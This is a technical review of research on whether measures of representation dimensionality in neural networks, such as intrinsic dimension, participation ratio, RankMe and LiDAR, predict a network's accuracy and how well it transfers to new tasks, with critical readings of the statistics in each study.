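Ansuini and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension by dividing the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In many dimensions, volume grows so quickly with distance that the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. If the density of points is constant over those distances, the average logarithm of the ratio is one divided by the intrinsic dimension. The second neighbour is typically about 9% further away than the first in 12 dimensions, and about 4% in 25.

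"Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks" (Ansuini et al., 2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer in 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets. The estimates, from about 2,000 training images, ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension had a lower top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 over all 14 networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. The error was measured with each network's own head, on the task it was trained for.

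The relationship holds across architectures but may not hold across training runs of the same architecture. When Ansuini and colleagues trained the same VGG-16 50 times on CIFAR-10, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003, so the estimate would not have helped anyone pick the best run. They think the runs differed too little in accuracy for a relationship to appear.

PCA gave a k90 of about 200 for the last hidden layer of VGG-16, where the intrinsic dimension was about 18. Across that network's layers, k90 followed much the same curve with trained and random weights, whereas the intrinsic dimension was flat with random weights and rose and then fell with trained ones. The evidence for the paper's conclusion that PCA misses the link to accuracy is weaker, because the paper doesn't report the correlation between k90 and test error across the 14 networks.

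Later work also found that accuracy tends to be higher when intrinsic dimension is lower. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) reports this for natural and medical images, and derives that the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer is at most that of the training data. Differences in intrinsic dimension between networks trained on different datasets may therefore come partly from the data. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that Llama models with a lower last-layer intrinsic dimension answered more questions correctly, but calls the measure a weak proxy.

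### Participation ratio in the last layer

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks with a higher participation ratio tended to be more accurate. The study covered 52 image classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 million to 306 million weights and ImageNet accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. Yadav computed the participation ratio of each network's last representation on 2,000 images, once with photographs from ImageNet and once with photographs from CIFAR-10.

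Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so Yadav also calculated partial correlations that control for size. He regressed the participation ratio and the accuracy each on the logarithm of the number of weights, then correlated the residuals.

| Correlation with accuracy | ImageNet images | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, last representation | +0.50 | +0.64 |
| The same, controlling for size | +0.67 | +0.75 |
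| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| The same, controlling for size | −0.71 | −0.72 |

*Total compression* is the logarithm of the last layer's participation ratio divided by the first layer's, so it is negative if the participation ratio falls from the first layer to the last. The two sets of correlations can both hold only if the first layer's ratio generally rises with accuracy even more steeply than the last layer's. The compression result therefore depends heavily on the first layer, where the network has done little processing of the image.

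Yadav does not make clear what "accuracy" means in the CIFAR-10 column. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs and needs a new head to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Yadav calls this a transfer evaluation but describes neither a new head nor further training. The accuracy may be ImageNet accuracy, in which case the 0.75 would relate the geometry of CIFAR-10 representations to accuracy on ImageNet. The partial correlation of 0.67 is the relevant figure for the task the networks were trained for.

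Controlling for size does not control for other properties that vary between networks, such as the width of the last layer, the normalisation and the training recipe. Networks from one family share most of these properties, so 52 networks provide far fewer than 52 independent observations.

Yadav also trained 11 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. The participation ratio was 1.9 for the least accurate network (84.0%) and 4.2 for the most accurate (95.3%). The correlation between participation ratio and accuracy, calculated from the published values, is 0.98.

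The sign of the correlation reversed for language models. Yadav further trained eight encoders (BERT and its relatives, which read a whole text at once) to classify the film reviews of SST-2. The correlation between effective dimensionality and accuracy was −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for size. The best model, ELECTRA-base, had an accuracy of 95.3% and a participation ratio of 1.27, while the worst, BERT-tiny, had 83.5% and 4.43. For four encoders trained on MNLI, the correlation was −0.94.

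For 15 language models that generate text, Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality", which is the last layer's participation ratio. That ratio is also the numerator of compression, so some positive correlation is to be expected. Yadav did not measure these models' accuracy.

### Neural collapse

The number of classes may explain the change of sign. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image network on seven datasets, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They observed neural collapse, in which each class shrank to a tight clump in the last layer and the class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two means approached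 −1/(C − 1), which is as far apart as C equally spaced directions can be.

The means of C classes, measured from their overall average, span at most C − 1 directions. In a fully collapsed layer with equally common classes, the variance is the same in each of these directions, so the rank and the participation ratio are both C − 1, and k90 is 90% of C − 1, rounded up. For two classes, k90 and the participation ratio are both 1, and for ten classes both are 9. For 1,000 classes, k90 is 900 and the participation ratio is 999, if the layer is wide enough. These values depend only on the number of classes, so they are the same for every fully collapsed network with the same number of classes, whatever its accuracy on new images.

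Partial collapse affects the two measures very differently. Suppose a layer of 512 units represents ten classes, with a total variance of 1 between class means and the variance within classes spread evenly over all 512 directions.

| Variance within classes | Participation ratio | k90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 12.9 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 19.8 | 359 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 410 |

k90 jumps from 9 to 205 when the within-class variance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, because the nine class directions no longer hold 90% of the total.

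Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy kept improving during this phase and suggested that collapse helps. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) dispute this in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They found that training images often collapse but test images do not. Adding training data made the test images more collapsed and the training images less collapsed. In several settings, more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new images.

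They also argue that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. Networks that see each training example at most once never collapse, yet can be as accurate as networks that fit their training set exactly. One can also construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set and behaves like a random function on everything else. A count computed on training images may therefore be a better indicator of how long training ran than of accuracy on new images.

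Yadav's results mostly fit the idea that the participation ratio moves towards C − 1, where C is the number of classes, as networks get better. The ratios fall towards 1 in the SST-2 encoders, which have two classes, and rise towards 9 in the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has ten. A ratio well below 9 means that a few contrasts, perhaps animals against vehicles, dominate the variance. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, C − 1 is 999, which is more dimensions than the last layer of some networks has. Such a high target would favour a positive correlation between the ratio and accuracy.

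But Yadav's data also contain a counterexample. When Yadav trained three of the same architectures on CIFAR-10 again for another experiment, the networks were less accurate than the first time and had much higher participation ratios.

| Network | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4%, ratio 4.1 | 86.8%, ratio 9.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.6%, ratio 3.8 | 85.9%, ratio 9.2 |
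| DenseNet-121 | 95.3%, ratio 4.2 | 88.4%, ratio 10.0 |

The less accurate versions are close to 9. A higher ratio predicts higher accuracy almost perfectly across the 11 networks of the main experiment, but it predicts lower accuracy between the two versions of each architecture. Yadav does not explain the difference.

The C − 1 limit also applies only to networks that arrange their classes in this way. A linear head can separate 1,000 classes if they sit at the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, which has 1,024 corners. The participation ratio would then be about 10, a hundredth of the fully collapsed value. In regression, the targets set the limit. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that test error rose when the intrinsic dimension of a network's predictions fell below that of the targets, so a lower dimension is not always better in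 regression either.

### Does changing the dimension change the accuracy?

Yadav claims that the relationship is causal in both directions, based on two tests of the three networks in the second experiment. In one, Yadav added random noise to the last representation and left the head unchanged. In the other, Yadav projected the representation onto its leading components.

As the noise increased, the participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 over 21 measurements. The correlation doesn't show that higher dimension lowers accuracy, because the noise affects both. Independent noise in every unit adds variance in every direction, which raises the participation ratio, and hides some of the information that the head uses, which lowers accuracy. The two would therefore correlate strongly even if neither affected the other. Yadav obtained similar correlations with four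 types of noise, but the same objection applies to all of them.

The size of the effect is also evidence against a causal link. At the highest noise level, ResNet-18's ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. ResNet-34 lost 1.7 points with a similar rise. DenseNet-121 lost 75.7 points as its ratio rose by 666, and this one drop accounts for most of the variation in accuracy behind the pooled correlation.

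A cleaner test changes the effective dimensionality while preserving the information. If every direction has nonzero variance, whitening ResNet-18's last representation and adjusting the head's weights to compensate would raise the participation ratio from 9.8 to 512 without changing any prediction.

The projection test lowered the dimension, and accuracy did not improve.

| Variance kept (ResNet-18) | Components | Participation ratio | Change in accuracy, points |
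|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 48 | 9.6 | −0.03 |
| 95% | 16 | 8.8 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.1 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 8 | 7.4 | −3.02 |
| 70% | 7 | 6.5 | −5.18 |

Keeping only the components that hold 95% of the variance changed accuracy by an average of −0.03 points over the three networks. DenseNet-121 gained 0.02 points, which is two photographs out of 10,000. If a lower dimension caused better generalisation, accuracy should have risen. The head hardly used the weak components on this task. In all three networks, nine components were enough, and dropping to eight lowered accuracy by between 2.1 and 3.3 points. Neural collapse predicts nine, one less than the number of classes.

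### Local dimension and model size

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, returned to intrinsic dimension and found that the scale of measurement matters. They estimated the dimension around each image from the distances to its K nearest neighbours, then averaged over images. A small K covers only the image's immediate surroundings, while a large K covers much more of the cloud of representations. They mainly studied the ConvNeXt family of image classifiers, using photographs from a brain-scanning study.

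With a neighbourhood size of K = 100, networks with lower dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy. The relationship weakened as K grew, and with two alternative estimators it sometimes changed sign at large K. It also held, more weakly, across 51 networks from four architectures. However, Yu and colleagues chose K for that comparison from the values that had worked best before, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is.

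They conclude that global dimension fails to capture the relationship. But their "global" dimension is the same neighbour-based estimate with a larger K, not the participation ratio or k90, so this finding doesn't contradict Yadav's.

Model size could produce much of the correlation between local dimension and accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the number of weights correlates at −0.76 with local dimension and at 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy. If dimension and accuracy were related only through size, their correlation would still be about −0.76 × 0.95, or −0.72. The main analyses do not control for size. Yu and colleagues offer the drop in dimension as a geometric explanation of why larger networks do better, but the correlations are equally consistent with size improving accuracy in some other way and lowering local dimension as a side effect.

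### Networks that memorise wrong labels

A network can fit randomly shuffled labels perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new data, so a dimension that tracks generalisation should identify such a network. When Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST, the intrinsic dimension grew through the second half of a small network, whereas with correct labels it fell. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Ma and colleagues in which the last layer's intrinsic dimension at first fell during training on noisy labels, then rose as the network overfitted. A rise is not a reliable sign of overfitting, though, because Ansuini and colleagues also saw a slow rise in a VGG-16 that was trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels and did not overfit much.

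Component counts are less consistent. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) gave random labels to a growing share of the training images, trained networks until most fitted these labels almost perfectly, and computed k99 separately for the images of each class. As the share of random labels grew, k99 rose in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, but fell in AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet.

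These counts are for images grouped by their corrupted labels. At high corruption, each group mixes images from all the true classes, so its count could rise even if the network represented every image as before. Ketha and Ramaswamy report that the counts increased with corruption when the images were grouped by their true labels. In the AlexNet experiments, whether memorisation raises or lowers the count therefore seems to depend on how the images are grouped.

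They also found that poor test accuracy does not always come from poor representations. They classified each test image by finding the class whose principal components made the smallest angle with the image's representation. In the MNIST network with 80% corruption, this rule, applied to the best layer, was 51 points more accurate than the network itself, even though the components were computed using the corrupted labels. The layer held much of the information needed to classify new images, but the network's output did not use it. A measure computed only on that layer, such as a component count or an intrinsic dimension, could not show how badly the later layers used this information.

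### The low-rank simplicity bias

Low dimension and good accuracy could go together without either causing the other if training favours simple solutions and simple solutions tend to be right. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2021) proposed a version of this idea, that deeper networks are biased towards solutions whose representations have a low effective rank. Later theory, such as *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024), cites this work.

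*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) explains how weight decay can produce such a bias, using a simplified network that is linear except at the end. If L layers together produce a matrix of representations with singular values $\sigma_i$, the smallest weight penalty that achieves this grows with

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

With 20 layers the exponent is 0.1, so a singular value of 100 contributes 1.58 and one of 0.01 still contributes 0.63. The penalty roughly counts the directions in use, whatever their strength, so it favours using few of them.

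For this model, the paper constructs a better solution than full neural collapse in every layer. In it, each class corresponds to a pair chosen from r items. Five items make ten pairs and 45 make 990, so the rank in the middle layers grows only with the square root of the number of classes. This is one reason a network may still distinguish all its classes when the count is well below C − 1.

It is less certain how far the theory extends to ordinary networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that researchers had established the low-rank bias mainly for linear networks and had done little work on nonlinear ones. It also cites evidence that an extreme preference for simple solutions can worsen performance on data unlike the training data.

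*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracked an effective rank during training in fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10. The rank fell sharply after a short initial phase, and it fell further in networks with more weights, by a factor of up to 300. This does not show that the participation ratio or k90 fell, because the rank depends on the scale of the weights as well as on the shape of the spectrum. In the largest ResNet, the rank fell to zero in most layers, whereas the participation ratio and k90 are at least 1 in any layer that varies at all.

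A bias towards low rank would also not show that low rank causes good accuracy. When researchers forced the rank down with a bottleneck, accuracy improved little or not at all compared with sharpness-aware minimisation.

### Measures, layers or models?

| Study | Networks | Classes | Measure | More accurate networks have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | 14 image classifiers | 1,000 | Intrinsic dimension | a lower value |
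| Yu and colleagues | ConvNeXt family | 1,000 | Local intrinsic dimension | a lower value |
| Yadav | 52 image classifiers | 1,000 | Participation ratio | a higher value |
| Yadav | 11 trained from scratch | 10 | Participation ratio | a higher value |
| Yadav | 8 language encoders | 2 | Participation ratio | a lower value |

Ansuini and colleagues and Yadav both measured the last representation before the head, so the choice of layer does not explain their disagreement. The choice of images might contribute, because Ansuini and colleagues used training images and Yadav used ImageNet's validation images. Hui and colleagues showed that collapse can be strong on training images and absent on validation images.

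The difference in measures is the more likely explanation, because intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio can change independently. Suppose each class forms a cloud on a curved ten-dimensional surface, and training shrinks every cloud to half its size. All distances within a cloud halve, so the ratio between an image's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours does not change, and the intrinsic dimension stays at 10 as long as those neighbours belong to the image's own class. The participation ratio does change, because the class means now account for a larger share of the variance. A better ImageNet network could therefore have a higher participation ratio because its class means spread over more directions, and a lower intrinsic dimension because its representations vary locally in fewer directions.

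Nobody has shown that the choice of measure explains the difference in sign between the two studies. Both include ResNets and VGG networks, but Ansuini and colleagues do not report participation ratios and Yadav does not report intrinsic dimensions. Measuring both quantities on the same networks and images would show whether the sign depends on the measure.

The correlation also depends on which networks are compared, even with a single measure. Yadav's participation ratio correlates positively with accuracy across image classifiers and negatively across language encoders. On CIFAR-10, the sign of the correlation depends on whether the comparison is between different architectures in one experiment or between two trainings of the same architecture.

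## Does it predict how well new heads transfer to other tasks?

Researchers often reuse a trained network by freezing it and training a new linear head on its last representation to recognise classes the network never saw. Among networks that are about equally accurate on their original task, those whose representations of each original class spread over more dimensions usually transfer better. The evidence is weaker when dimensionality is measured over a whole layer, and much of it disappears after controlling for layer width.

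Early evidence that higher dimension helps came from neuroscience. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) compared image networks by the effective dimensionality of their responses to natural images. Higher-dimensional networks were better at predicting brain activity in monkeys and humans and at learning new categories of images. The networks also differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of dimension.

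### Equal accuracy, unequal transfer

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, removed one of those differences by comparing networks with similar accuracy on the task they were trained on. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds for each architecture. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on training images and reached 88% to 95% on test images. They then froze each network and trained a new head on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10's. For two architectures, they also trained heads on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.

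They tried to predict the accuracy of these heads from 18 measures, all computed on CIFAR-10 images. The participation ratio was one of them, but they computed it separately for the cloud of points that each class forms, then averaged over classes. Another was the *effective dimension*, which comes from asking how far one can compress two class clouds before a linear head fails to separate them. Project both clouds onto N random directions, and let $N_{crit}$ be the smallest N at which they stay separable at least half the time. Then

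$$N_{crit} = \frac{2\,D_{eff}}{\Psi_{eff}\,(1 + 1/R_{eff}^2)}.$$

$D_{eff}$ is the effective dimension and $R_{eff}$ is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. Both give more weight to the points that matter most for placing the boundary. The *utility* $\Psi_{eff}$ lies between 0 and 1, and falls towards 0 when training squeezes the clouds without making them easier to separate. Apart from the utility, this is the formula for how many classes a layer can hold, rearranged to give the number of units. A lower effective dimension therefore makes the *original* classes easier to separate.

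The relationship was reversed for new classes. On their conference poster, Chou and colleagues list the correlations for 16 settings, each combining an architecture, an optimiser and a target dataset, with up to 48 networks per setting. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation with the new head's accuracy.

| Measure on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
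| Utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio of each class | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Numerical rank of each class | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Average covariance between units | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Activation sparsity | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

The participation ratio reached at least 0.67 in 14 of the 16 settings and failed in two, both with the AdamW optimiser. Test accuracy was a poor guide, and in nine settings the networks that did better on CIFAR-10 test images tended to transfer worse. (One sentence on the poster has the direction backwards, stating that a larger dimension indicates failure. All the poster's correlations for effective dimension are positive.)

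The sparsity row is hard to interpret because Chou and colleagues write that higher values mean more silent units, but their formula counts nonzero activations. If they used the formula as written, the positive correlations mean that networks with denser activations transferred better.

These results don't carry over to k90 or any other whole-layer count. Suppose ten class means have 1 unit of variance spread evenly over nine directions, and the classes share a further 0.1 units of within-class variance in other directions. k90 is then 9 whether each class's cloud has a participation ratio of 2 or 200. The whole-layer count depends mainly on how the class means are arranged, and the quantity that predicted transfer lies in the 10% of variance that k90 ignores.

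Chou and colleagues suggest that a low effective dimension means the network relies on few features and uses them inefficiently, as when it recognises cows by the grass behind them. They did not test this by changing the dimension directly. The earlier work they cite is divided on whether low dimension hurts generalisation. Galanti and colleagues found in 2022 that neural collapse can extend to new classes if the network trains on many classes with many images each. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that training for diverse, uncorrelated features improves performance on unfamiliar data.

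The finding has two limits. Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but transfer poorly, so a comparison only makes sense between networks that have learned the original task about equally well. The finding also doesn't extend to familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. On copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, fog or altered brightness, where the original head still applies, accuracy on the unaltered images was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

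### Two sets of ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues then used the method to choose between two sets of pretrained weights, a choice that practitioners face. The PyTorch library offers 20 image architectures with two sets of ImageNet weights each, and the newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. They measured each set's effective dimension and utility on 100 random pairs of ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class. If one set scored higher on both measures by more than the measurement error, they predicted it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained new heads on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, textures and skin lesions.

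The predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), while choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. This table shows six of the architectures, with the older weights first in each pair of numbers.

| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy | Effective dimension | Accuracy on Stanford Cars | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y (1.6GF) | 78.0%, 80.9% | 11.1, 8.6 | 53.9%, 40.6% | 8 of 9 |
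| ResNet-152 | 78.3%, 82.3% | 9.5, 9.1 | 48.0%, 40.6% | 7 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5%, 81.6% | 9.2, 10.6 | 42.3%, 47.5% | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.9%, 85.3% | 9.6, 8.9 | 80.0%, 77.9% | 7 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 85.2%, 88.1% | 9.6, 6.5 | 84.2%, 87.2% | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7%, 88.6% | 9.9, 8.3 | 85.5%, 88.9% | 1 of 9 |

Chou and colleagues write that the method gave predictions for 15 architectures, which would make 135 across nine datasets, but their table holds only 14 architectures, which makes 126. The poster includes the missing one, a ResNeXt, for which five of nine predictions were right. Including it lowers the accuracy only slightly, from 73% (92 of 126) to 72% (97 of 135).

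The 37% figure for ImageNet accuracy equals 67 of 180, which suggests that it covers all 20 architectures, including those on which the method made no prediction. On the 14 in the table, choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave the better set of weights in 40 of 126 cases, or 32%, so the method's lead is a little wider than reported. But always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 cases, or 67%. The method's seven-case advantage over that rule comes entirely from the Wide ResNet, the only architecture for which it favoured the newer weights.

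The 126 cases are therefore far from independent. If the newer weights of most architectures share changes to the training recipe, most of the table repeats the single observation that these changes lowered the effective dimension and harmed transfer. Both effects reversed on one architecture, which is encouraging, but this is only one case.

Effective dimension fails most clearly as a predictor for the vision transformers, where only 12 of 27 predictions were right. ViT-L/16 had the largest drop in effective dimension in the table, yet its transfer improved on five of the nine datasets. The transformers' two weight sets also differ from those of the other models. One adds a linear classifier to a pretrained network, and the other comes from fine-tuning that network end to end on ImageNet.

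Other measures worked about as well as effective dimension and utility. When Chou and colleagues repeated the test with alternatives, alone or in pairs, including the participation ratio, the numerical rank and a measure of neural collapse, the share of correct predictions ranged from 62% to 76%. All of them predicted better than ImageNet accuracy did, and some did slightly better than the chosen pair. The benefit also shrinks if the whole network trains on the new task. On flowers and cars, networks that started from either set of weights ended at similar accuracy, although those with the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

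### Late layers that lose rank

The comparisons so far concern the last representation of different networks. Within one network, rank and transfer can fall together from layer to layer, a pattern called the *tunnel effect* after a 2023 paper of that name. In Chou and colleagues' summary, linear probes on the later layers are less accurate on new data, and those layers' representations of the new data have lower numerical rank (fewer singular values above a small cut-off). The later layers preserve accuracy on the original classes but discard information that other tasks could use, so a probe on a middle layer may transfer better than one on the last.

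Some of the same researchers later found a way to make the effect stronger or weaker. Masarczyk and colleagues, in the 2025 study of the softmax, varied its *temperature*, a number T that divides the class scores before they enter the softmax. They describe a chain of events that follows from a high temperature:

1. All classes get nearly the same probability at first, so the network has to produce much larger scores before it can reduce its loss.
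2. It does this by lining up the strongest direction of each layer's weights with the strongest direction of the activations that enter the layer. These gains multiply from layer to layer, so the strongest direction grows exponentially with depth.
3. The other directions fall behind, and the numerical rank drops. The gradient for a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the activations entering that layer, which makes it hard for the network to recover.

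The next table compares ordinary training with training at a high temperature. "Rank" is the numerical rank of the class scores. "Shortfall" is the relative drop in probe accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset from the best layer to the last.

| Training data | Network | Rank, ordinary | Rank, high T | Shortfall, ordinary | Shortfall, high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |
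| 100 ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 73 | 45 | 58% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |

The top three rows fit the idea that representations transfer less well when they lose rank. Training at high temperature also let the ResNet-34 nearly finish its original task in earlier layers. A probe came within 1% of the last layer's accuracy on the original classes after 68% of the layers, whereas with ordinary training this happened only at the final layer.

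The bottom two rows are evidence against rank being the cause of the shortfall. In the ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, the shortfall nearly doubled while the rank stayed at 9. However, the rank of the scores can't vary much with ten classes, and the probes use the representation rather than the scores, so the representation may have changed in ways this measure misses. VGG-19 lost more than a third of its rank, yet its shortfall shrank slightly. Ordinary training had already compressed this network, and Masarczyk and colleagues attribute that compression to its small initial scores.

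Low rank did help with a different task, recognising that an image belongs to none of the network's classes. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC of one detection method rose from 0.64 after ordinary training to 0.77 after training at high temperature. Masarczyk and colleagues regard this as a general trade-off between detecting unfamiliar images and learning to classify them.

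### Choosing self-supervised networks without labels

The most direct use of effective dimensionality as a predictor of transfer is in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from images without labels. In the most common kind, the network is given two altered versions of each image, called views, and learns to produce similar outputs for them. During training, a small extra network called the projector turns the representation into an embedding. Researchers discard the projector afterwards. Such a network can reach a low loss by *collapsing*, meaning that its outputs vary along only a few directions. The loss is a poor guide to quality, so choosing between training runs usually requires labels.

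RankMe, the entropy rank over singular values, can be used to choose training settings without labels. A researcher trains the network with several settings, computes RankMe on the embeddings of about 25,600 training images, and keeps the setting with the highest value. Garrido and colleagues tested this rule on 110 networks from five training methods and trained new heads on 11 datasets. On average, the network chosen with RankMe was less than half a point worse than the one chosen with ImageNet labels.

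The theory behind the rule is about training accuracy, which rises with the rank of a head's input until the rank exceeds the number of classes. Extending it to accuracy on new data requires that linear heads don't overfit and that the rank on one dataset tracks the rank on others. In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, training and test accuracy were highly correlated, and the rank on ImageNet had correlations above 0.99 with the rank on the other datasets. With few or noisy labels, however, extra components can lower test accuracy. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against using RankMe to compare networks from different training methods.

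*α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) fits a power law to the spectrum, so that the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and rates a representation by how close α is to 1. For a layer of 1,000 units, k90 is 815 if α is 0.5, 473 if α is 1 and 6 if α is 2. RankMe is highest for the flattest spectrum, where α is 0, whereas α-ReQ favours α close to 1. α-ReQ's criterion draws on the theory of benign overfitting. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by members of the same team, reported that α close to 1 was associated with better transfer across architectures, training objectives and tasks.

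Garrido and colleagues compared α-ReQ with RankMe and found that α-ReQ sometimes failed badly. When they used each rule to select the learning rate for the VICReg method and evaluated heads on the embeddings, the network chosen by α-ReQ reached 36.2% on ImageNet, while the one chosen by RankMe reached 59.7%, equal to the best available. On other datasets, α-ReQ did slightly better on average in this comparison but had larger drops in the worst cases. They also found that the embeddings' spectra did not follow a power law, so the fitted slope may mean little there.

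*LiDAR* addresses a more basic problem, which is that a high rank can come from directions that carry nothing useful. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, therefore compare two kinds of variation. They produce several views of each image and compute one covariance matrix, $\Sigma_b$, for the differences between images and another, $\Sigma_w$, for the differences between views of the same image. LiDAR is the entropy rank of the eigenvalues of

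$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose a representation has four independent directions with variance 1 each, so its ordinary entropy rank is 4. In two of them, 90% of the variance lies between images, and in the other two only 10% does. The four eigenvalues are the ratios of between-image to within-image variance, 9, 9, 1/9 and 1/9, which give a LiDAR of about 2.1. The two directions that mostly reflect how the views were altered add little to it. Rescaling or mixing the directions doesn't change LiDAR, because the change cancels between the two matrices (apart from the effect of a small constant that Thilak and colleagues add to $\Sigma_w$ for stability).

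The table compares the ranking of networks by each measure with their ranking by the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
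| I-JEPA, all settings chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR usually correlated best with probe accuracy, but part of its advantage comes from using altered images, which also improved RankMe in every comparison. When all settings of I-JEPA varied at random, RankMe on altered images correlated best.

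Selecting networks by RankMe lost much more accuracy here than in Garrido and colleagues' tests. Among the I-JEPA networks with one setting varied at a time, the best reached 70.6% accuracy, the one selected using LiDAR 67.9% and the one selected using RankMe 56.8%. I-JEPA and data2vec have no projector of the usual kind, so Thilak and colleagues computed RankMe on the encoder's output instead of on embeddings. In I-JEPA, that rank rose sharply early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

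For VICReg, LiDAR correlated positively with probe accuracy when computed on the representation, but the correlation could be negative on the high-dimensional embeddings. LiDAR also depends on how each method produces its views, so it is hard to use for comparing networks trained with different methods.

### Two hundred and sixty networks

The tests above mostly compare runs of a single method. Someone choosing a network from a public library must compare a more varied set, usually without the projectors. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) collected 260 pretrained vision networks and fitted a least-squares head with a small fixed penalty on each of six image datasets. It computed every measure on the backbone's representations and correlated the ranks with test accuracy. The table gives the range across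 the six datasets, first for all networks together and then within each of four architecture families (ConvNeXt, RegNet, ResNet and vision transformers).

| Measure | All networks | Within a family |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.09 to 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.94 |
| RankMe divided by layer width | −0.55 to 0.01 | −0.83 to 0.39 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.76 to −0.18 | −0.95 to 0.28 |

RankMe looks like a weak predictor of transfer when all the networks are ranked together and a strong one within a family, where 23 of the 24 correlations were significant. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that it should not be used to rank networks of different architectures together.

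In the middle row, where RankMe is divided by the width of the layer, only one of the 24 correlations within families was significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative. Larger networks in a family tend to be more accurate and often have wider last layers, and wider layers tend to have a higher RankMe. The strong results may therefore reflect little more than the size of the network, which is known without computing RankMe. Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of weights when they tested intrinsic dimension, and it remained significant on five of the six datasets, but they report no such control for RankMe.

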